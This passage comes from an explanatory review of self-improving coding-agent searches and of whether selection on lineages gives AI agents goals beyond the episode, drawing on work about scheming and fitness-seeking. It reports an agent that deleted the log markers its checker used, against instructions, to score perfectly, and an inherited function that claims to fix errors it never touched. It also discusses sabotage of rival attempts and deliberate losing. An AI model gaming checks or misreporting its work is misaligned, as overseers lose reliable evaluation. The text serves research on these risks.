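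A similar draw decides which agent to test next, but it counts only each agent's own results. The search runs one test at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing. It creates a new child whenever the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 tests each. At the end, the search returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate based on its own results, which makes it less likely to pick an agent that got lucky on a few tests.

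### A lower score but a better clade

Suppose the tree contains two agents, A and B, that have one child each. Every agent has taken 20 tests.

| Agent | Own passes | Passes in its clade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| A's child | 6 of 20 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| B's child | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

A scores higher than B, but B has the better clade. With τ = 1, B's draw is higher than A's about nine times in ten, so the search will usually give B another child before A. If the draws used each agent's own results, A's would be higher about four times in five. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would also give A more weight, 0.37 against 0.19 for B.

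B's child beats both A and B in most draws. Pooling results generally has this effect, because an agent's clade rate is a weighted average of its own rate and its children's clade rates. If descendants have raised it above the agent's own rate, at least one child must have a clade rate higher than the agent's. An ancestor like B therefore gets another child only when its draw happens to be higher than its best descendant's. The estimate has more effect on A, which scores well itself but loses priority because its child is weak.

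### What the theorem proves

The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes the second half of its name from a theorem about CMP. Theorem 1 states that an oracle giving the true CMP of any agent would be enough to implement a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters, and there is no reward along the way.
- An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
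- Finding proofs is free, and the machine already knows how to calculate an agent's true score.
- Each self-edit uses one unit of a known, finite budget.

In this setting, the machine compares a parent agent with its new child, chooses one to continue from, and can never return to the other. The final agent must then come from the chosen agent's clade, so the expected final score after each choice is the CMP of the agent chosen. A Gödel machine picks the agent with the higher expected final score, and an oracle for CMP supplies both values.

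The proof is short because it assumes an oracle that can predict how well future agents will score, which is the hard part. The theorem does not show that the pooled pass rate is close to CMP. It also does not show that the practical search is optimal, since that search keeps the whole tree and can return to any branch.

### How well clade results predict success

Wang and colleagues checked the estimate on completed search trees. For each method, they measured the correlation between the value it uses to choose parents and the best score among each agent's descendants. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use an agent's own score as that value. The weighted correlations count agents more heavily when their predictions are based on more tests.

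| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

A clade's results include those of its best member, which would make prediction too easy. Wang and colleagues therefore left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained the best descendant. The clade estimate still did better in every column, though its unweighted lead over SICA on SWE-bench is small. The researchers also judged each method on the tree it had grown, and some trees may have been easier to predict than others. Agents in one tree share many descendants, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents would.

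The same team compared the best agents that each method found with 800 tests, using the same starting agent and language models.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot | Computing time on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

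The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 SWE-bench tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32. The Polyglot percentages fit a set of 59 tasks, which would make the lead there two tasks as well. Differences this small could easily be luck. The time saving is much larger, but some of it comes from running tests and edits in parallel, which does not depend on how the search chooses parents. SICA's SWE-bench run broke down after 360 tests because its prompts grew too long for the language model.

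In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, the best agent reached 61.4%, up from 53.2%. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its original ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people. Its lead over SWE-agent is only one task, so the improvement over the ancestor is better evidence that the search found something generally useful. However, the long run had no comparison group without clade scoring.

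### Hyperagents and the Mendel Gödel Machine

Selection can only choose among the children that agents produce, and later systems have mostly tried to improve how agents produce them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that proposes each improvement is fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved this step into the code that agents inherit. A *hyperagent* combines a *task agent*, which solves problems, with a *meta agent*, which edits both the task agent and itself.

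Much as before, an agent's chance of being chosen as a parent rises with its own score and falls with its number of working children. The paper describes this as favouring agents that produce strong descendants, but the rule as described does not use the descendants' scores. The main experiments kept the rule fixed, while a preliminary experiment let the system try to improve it.

Hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The team then moved hyperagents evolved on those last two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They were still good at producing improved task agents there, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent.

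Selection on agents' own scores was therefore enough to preserve better ways of making successors. A good meta agent tends to produce high-scoring children, which inherit it and are then more likely to become parents. The features that evolved included a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance, which help later edits more than the current task. The meta agent is also given the number of iterations left, and its job is to make changes that may improve results many generations later. Some of the long-term planning may therefore come from the instructions and the language model, with selection adding to it.

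*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws agents based on clade results, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, but changes the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems showed the editing agent one failed attempt at one task. The new system can also show it one agent's attempts at two tasks, or attempts at the same task by two agents from different lineages.

A simple model in the paper explains why comparison should help. Each task requires several parts of an agent's code to be correct. One failure shows only that at least one part is wrong. If an agent fails two tasks for the same reason, the fault must be in a part that both tasks use. If another agent passes a task that the first one failed, its attempt helps rule out parts that were not at fault. The editor then has fewer places to look and is more likely to fix the fault.

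Comparing lineages also changes which agents get descendants. When only one of the two agents solved the task, the one that failed becomes the parent and the successful one serves as an example. An agent drawn because its clade did well may therefore help a rival lineage produce a child. This spreads a lineage's useful tricks to its competitors, which should weaken selection for those tricks, as a shared store of recorded matches would in a league. But the rival sees only how the agent tackled a coding task, so a trait that improves only self-editing would probably stay in its own lineage.

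Liu and colleagues report that their system raised the Polyglot score of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The resulting agent scored 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because their system inherits its draws from the earlier one, they credit its advantage to the richer evidence.

Other work has changed how long the outer loop waits for results. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system that uses clade results to choose which agent to test, so edits with no immediate benefit can still count. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a judge instead compares agents before any of their tests finish. A benefit that comes generations later can then count only if the judge foresees it, as with the overseer in myopic training.

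### What clade scoring favours

Clade scoring favours code that produces good successors in any generation. Clear code or a better editing tool may help an agent's descendants several generations later, even if it doesn't raise the agent's own score. CMP covers descendants up to the end of the search, but the estimate includes only those that already exist and have been tested.

A new agent has no descendants, so a trait that lowers its score has to survive this first stage. The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes that fairly easy. An untested agent's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 40% chance of beating a rival that has drawn 0.6. This means it can have a child before it takes any tests. Even if it then fails most of its tests, it stays in the archive and may be chosen later.

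The trait also has to arise in the first place. The agents' edits usually start from a failed task and aim to prevent similar failures, so most changes are attempts to raise the score soon. A change that lowers the score but helps later generations would usually be a side effect, unless the editing agent planned it.

Wang and colleagues read some of the edits and found two habits that could help a lineage. One agent changed its code to make several rounds of self-edits whenever the search asked for one, which gives its lineage more changes for the same number of children. Many others saved records of their edits inside their own code, and later edits recorded changes to those records. The researchers think these records may encourage long-sighted improvement because they show how one edit affects the next. They did not test whether either habit helped, or whether clade scoring made it more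 common.

Agents can also inherit useless code. The published excerpt from the agent with repeated edits includes a function that is supposed to repair errors but only writes messages about repairs it might make, then reports that it has fixed the errors. An outer loop that uses only test results does little to remove such a function if it doesn't lower the score.

### Gaming the evaluation

In their main Darwin Gödel Machine runs, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that agents had memorised answers, even though the model proposing improvements could see the official tests for the failed task. They did find gaming in a side study that aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. A program checked the agents' logs for such claims and gave each agent a score of up to 2.

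One agent scored 1.67 by detecting false claims and removing them. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, but it left the underlying problem in place. It had removed the log markers that the checker relied on, although it had been instructed not to change them. The researchers hid the checking code from agents that were editing themselves, and report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

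The change raised this agent's own score immediately, so the agent did not give up any score to help its descendants. Any outer loop that selects on scores would favour it, even one that uses only current scores. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) raises a milder form of the problem, in which repeated selection on one benchmark produces agents suited to little else.

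Clade scoring could spread the effect of gaming more widely, because a descendant's false passes also count for all its ancestors. In the example of A and B, suppose that B never cheated but its child got six of its 15 passes by cheating. Without those six, B's clade would have 18 passes out of 40, the same as A's, and B would lose its advantage over A.

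## Whether selection on lineages gives agents goals beyond the episode

The worry that an outer loop makes agents far-sighted combines two claims. The first is that selection can spread behaviour that harms an agent now and helps its lineage later. The second is that the resulting agent is motivated by its lineage's success. The bacteria with the useful repeat fit the first claim, but nobody would say they are motivated by their lineage's success.

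Evidence that selection on lineages gives agents habits that help them get copied is weak evidence that it gives them the goal of having more descendants. An agent with that goal would look for new ways to achieve it, such as tampering with the score that decides which agents are copied, while an agent with only a habit will keep it even where it no longer helps.

### How long an episode really is

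In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it concerns consequences that come too late to affect training. He is referring to the "incentivized episode", the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring consequences, rather than an intuitive unit such as a game of chess. A consequence falls inside this period only if it happens and then affects an update. If training runs from January to the end of June, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, but it may be far shorter.

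Carlsmith illustrates the gap with an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 or give 10 to the next day's agent. Designers might call a day an episode, but they would still have to find out whether training pushes the agent to give. He believes basic rules like REINFORCE teach it to take the 1, because they compare actions within a day and don't credit the previous day's gift. He is unsure about an agent that doesn't know what happened the day before. On a good day, it may get more reward than it expected, and the rule would then strengthen whatever it had just done. For an agent that has no memory and changes slowly, this effect should average out, because good days are no more common when it gives than when it takes.

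He explains the limit in terms of gradients, the adjustments that an inner loop makes to the weights. A copy step changes an agent's weights without a gradient. If copying counts as training, the incentivized episode extends to the last comparison that an action can influence. For AlphaStar's main agents, which were never copied, the episode is still a single match. In Capture the Flag it could cover thousands of matches, and under clade scoring it includes the tests that descendants take.

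Carlsmith also published this part of his report as a forum post, *Two concepts of an "episode"*. One reader replied that the incentivized episode is a confused concept and that some of his conclusions about beyond-episode goals don't follow from it. The reader conceded that little may change if "impossible by definition" becomes "probably rare". The objection matters more for systems with several loops. By definition, training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything past the incentivized episode, but this doesn't help designers who have misjudged the episode's length. Carlsmith shares this concern and fears that readers will confuse his two concepts.

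Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for confessing its mistakes, the task and the confession are different episodes, even if they occur in the same conversation. By this definition, a match between two copies of AlphaStar contains two episodes, because one copy's win is the other's loss.

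### A test for costly traits

Some simple arithmetic shows when a copy step would favour a costly trait. Suppose that by the next comparison the trait has cost its carrier c, returned b to the carrier's own lineage and added s to the score of each rival. In the simplest case the lineage is one agent and its later self. If everyone starts level, the carrier's score changes by b − c and each rival's by s. Selection by rank responds only to the order of the scores, so the trait spreads if b − c is greater than s, or

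b − s > c.

The table applies this to a trait that costs 0.5.

| Situation | b | s | b − s | Does the trait spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carrier has a private environment | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The carrier weakens an opponent that all agents share | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| The league resets the carrier, an exploiter, before the benefit arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The first row is the dilemma in which Krueger and colleagues found that PBT produced cooperation. In the second row, the trait leaves its carrier 0.5 better off, but every rival gains 1, so the carrier ranks last.

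Selection can favor harming rivals as much as helping oneself. With b = 0 and s = −1, the left side is again 1 and the trait spreads. Redwood Research gives an example from language model training, where a common method grades several attempts at a problem against each other. An attempt that sabotaged the others would get a better relative grade, so training would reinforce the sabotage.

An agent's gains and losses affect selection only if they change its score. In the game experiments of Jaderberg and colleagues, fitness covered an agent's last ten episodes, so a loss earlier in the interval did not directly lower it. In Carlsmith's toy case of a thousand StarCraft agents, only the hundredth game counts, so an agent could lose the other 99 without lowering its score.

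A trait that passes the test may still not spread. Chance can outweigh a small advantage when scores are noisy. The inner loop also keeps running between comparisons and weakens any habit that lowers reward within an episode.

### Four traits in a league

The verdicts below come from analysis of published rules, and no one observed these traits in a league. The verdicts also assume a copy step like PBT's. AlphaStar's October league had no such step, so none of the four traits could have spread from one of its agents to another.

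| Trait | Who benefits | When | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning faster | Mainly the learner's own lineage | Once the new skills win matches | Passes if that is before the comparison |
| Leaving a future opponent weaker | Everyone who meets that opponent | In later matches against it | Fails in a large population |
| Losing on purpose to change matchmaking | The agent that loses | In its next few matches | Depends on how the league measures fitness |
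| Copies going easy on one another | The carrier's relatives | In the same match | Fails if one side's gain is the other's loss |

*Learning faster*, for instance by experimenting, is the most plausible of the four, because the agent's own later versions and their copies inherit the new skills. Rivals may learn a little from facing a stronger opponent, but they also lose to it more often. However, the benefit may come too late, as it did for a high learning rate in the ImageNet experiment.

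*Leaving a future opponent weaker* might mean holding back a strong attack so that the opponent never learns to stop it. If all agents meet this opponent equally often, they all benefit equally. The agent with this trait gets a small advantage only because the opponent is also one of its rivals. Suppose a population has 30 agents, the trait lowers one opponent's score by d, and the other 29 agents share the gain equally. The agent with the trait then improves by about d/28 relative to its average rival, so it would have to lower the opponent's score by about 14 to make up for a loss of 0.5. In a population of two, the opponent is the only rival, and lowering its score by slightly more than 0.25 would be enough.

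Losing on purpose has different effects in different leagues. PFSP usually gives an AlphaStar agent more matches against players that beat it, so an agent that threw a match would then face harder opponents. Capture the Flag matched agents of similar skill, so an agent that threw a match would then face weaker opponents, but the loss would also lower its rating, which was used as its fitness.

A league that matched agents by rating and selected them by recent win rate would be easier to exploit. An agent could lose its early matches on purpose, face weaker opponents, and raise its win rate from 50% to 70% just before the comparison. Then b would be 0.2, and c would be zero because the early losses would fall outside the scored period. The inner loop would still train against this habit, because each deliberate loss reduces reward.

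AlphaStar's reset rule has a similar loophole. A main exploiter that kept its win rate just below 70% would avoid an early reset and keep its weights until the time limit. But losing on purpose would lower its reward, and no process would copy it for lasting longer.

*Going easy on copies* fails in a game like StarCraft because deliberately losing a match only moves a win from one relative to another. The loser gives up as much as the winner gains, so b − s does not exceed c. Truncation selection is a partial exception, because a member in the middle of the ranking could lift a relative out of the bottom fifth without endangering itself. It would need to know which relative was in danger, or happen to help the right one by chance.

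In other games both copies can gain. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment on such a game with the language model Kimi K2.6. The model could in effect give up one point to give a copy of itself two. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

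Cooperating lowers an answer's own score by 1 and raises each of the other 15 scores by 2/15. In the test, c = 1, b = 0 and s = 2/15, so cooperation fails, even though the group does better when more of its members cooperate. Training therefore pushed the model towards defecting.

An outer loop that compared whole models could reverse this. If each model played only against its own copies, a model that always cooperated would average 1 point and one that always defected would average 0. The benefit would stay within the lineage, giving b = 2 and s = 0, so cooperation would pass in the outer loop even though the inner loop would remove it.

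Redwood Research also expects ordinary training to remove cooperation between episodes, because cooperating gives up reward in the current episode. A discussion on its blog mentions a possible exception, in which designers fix the randomness so that both copies always make the same choice. A cooperating pair would then earn more than a defecting one, but the discussion notes that this setup would be unlike normal training.

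### Whether selection is too weak to matter

Carlsmith suspects in *Scheming AIs* that an outer loop may select much more weakly than gradient descent. He gives no figures, but Capture the Flag supports this, since its inner loop learned from 1,000 games between changes to an agent's settings.

A copy step also conveys little information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Choosing the top fifth of a population conveys log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, about each member chosen. The results of 1,000 games can supply up to 1,000 bits, even if they show only whether the agent won each one. Gradient descent uses these results to adjust each weight separately, while copying keeps or discards a whole network.

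As Krueger and colleagues point out, most methods of tuning hyperparameters can influence a network's weights only through those hyperparameters. Population-based training (PBT) also copies the weights directly, including any habits the network has, and does this many times in one run.

Simple habits don't require much information either. The policy in the dilemma is a single number, and one bit is enough to tell a cooperator from a defector. An agent also doesn't need memory between matches to keep a habit. Without it, the agent can't remember a favour or carry out a plan over several games, but a fixed habit can persist in its weights, as cooperation did in the dilemma.

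The dilemma also allows a rough comparison of the two loops. In the earlier example of 100 agents, half of them mostly cooperative, one copy step raises the average rate of cooperation from 50% to about 59%. One inner-loop update lowers that average by 0.4 percentage points at the highest starting learning rate, and by 0.04 points at a tenth of that rate. A copy step can therefore cancel roughly 20 updates at the higher rate and 200 at the lower one. This fits the finding that cooperation survived when intervals were short.

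These ratios do not carry over to larger networks, where one update may change a habit much more or much less, but they suggest that the number of updates between comparisons matters. The ImageNet experiment had 2,400 updates between comparisons, so the inner loop probably determined what happened to any habit it penalised. PopuLoRA ranked its language-model adapters every ten training steps, so selection there had more chance of offsetting the inner loop's effect.

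Selection also needs variation among the members. PBT changes the hyperparameters when it copies a member but doesn't alter the copied weights, so at least one member must already have the habit that lowers its own reward, either by chance or as a side effect of training. A tendency to cooperate that depends on one number will arise easily this way, but a plan to help one's descendants is much less likely to, unless the inner loop has already taught the agent to plan and to understand its own training. The argument that selection is too weak is therefore most convincing for simple agents with complicated goals. In a capable language model, selection might only have to favour a new use for abilities the model already has.

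### From a habit to a goal

A goal is more useful than a habit when the best action depends on circumstances. For example, losing a match on purpose might help a lineage just after lineages are compared but ruin it just before. An agent can use this only if it can tell when the comparisons happen. A StarCraft agent sees the battlefield but not the league's schedule or ranking, so selection can't reward it for timing its losses. A language model could use what it may have read about how developers train and choose models.

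Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire a beyond-episode goal without an outer loop. In the first, the goal arises because nothing in training gives it a time limit. A model that learns to solve mathematics problems in five minutes may want a problem solved even if that happens after the five minutes are up. In the second, a model that cares about the future realises that performing well in training will help it later. It then earns more reward, so gradient descent strengthens the long-term goal.

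An outer loop can also give agents goals beyond the episode, because it can directly favour giving up reward in one episode for the sake of a later one. *Scheming AIs* cites Carl Shulman's suggestion that a model might develop a motive resembling reproductive fitness, extended over generations of training. The PBT experiments come nowhere near showing this.

Redwood Research describes a related idea, "fitness-seekers", which are AIs that aim at being selected or at something that closely causes it, such as reward. One type, the "influence-seeker", wants to keep shaping the AI's behaviour and will give up current reward to do so. Redwood expects it to care about its influence within roughly the period on which selection acts, perhaps until the current round of selection ends or throughout the model's use. If that is right, the selection horizon would roughly limit how far ahead the agent's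 goals extend. A PBT agent selected every million steps might care about surviving the next few comparisons, but selection would give it no reason to care about the next decade.

Redwood supports this by arguing that a model with a distant goal has to keep working out that being selected serves that goal. If training never requires this step, the model may lose it and simply seek selection for its own sake. Carlsmith's first route supports the opposite conclusion, since it assumes that limiting a goal to a certain period takes extra work. Which of them is right depends on what kinds of goal a network represents most easily, and neither has experiments that settle it. Carlsmith mentions that some people care about the next trillion years, although evolution has been selecting for only a few billion, but he doubts that this says much about AI. Redwood calls it far from certain that fitness-seekers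 will arise, and worries that they could adopt longer-term aims once they reflect on the ones they have.

Training can also work against beyond-episode goals. Before a model understands how its training works, developers can offer it less reward now in exchange for more later, and penalise it for accepting. Carlsmith sees this as a reason for optimism. An outer loop that favoured agents that accept the exchange would partly undo this training, so developers would need to check what their copy step rewards.

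The Kimi experiment offers some evidence that training a model's behaviour can also change its stated views. After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory of choice. Under this theory, only what an action causes matters, so an agent should defect against a copy of itself. When asked whether cooperating with a copy is irrational, the model said yes in 18 of 20 answers, compared with none before training. Across 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from favouring only a rival theory to favouring only the causal one, and two moved the other way.

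A model's stated views on decision theory are not the same as its goals, and *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* stresses that the researchers chose a simple environment to make the effect easy to observe. The inner loop also produced the change, which made the model less willing to help its copies. The result suggests that a language model might learn a general attitude as well as a habit if an outer loop rewarded helping copies, but no one has run that experiment.

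An adapted form of the dilemma could help to distinguish a fixed habit of cooperating from an aim at later reward. Researchers could give the agents a description of the rewards, let selection make them cooperative, and then change both the rewards and the description so that defecting at one step increases reward at the next. An agent with a fixed habit would keep cooperating until further training changed it, while an agent that aimed at later reward and could understand the description would start to defect at once.
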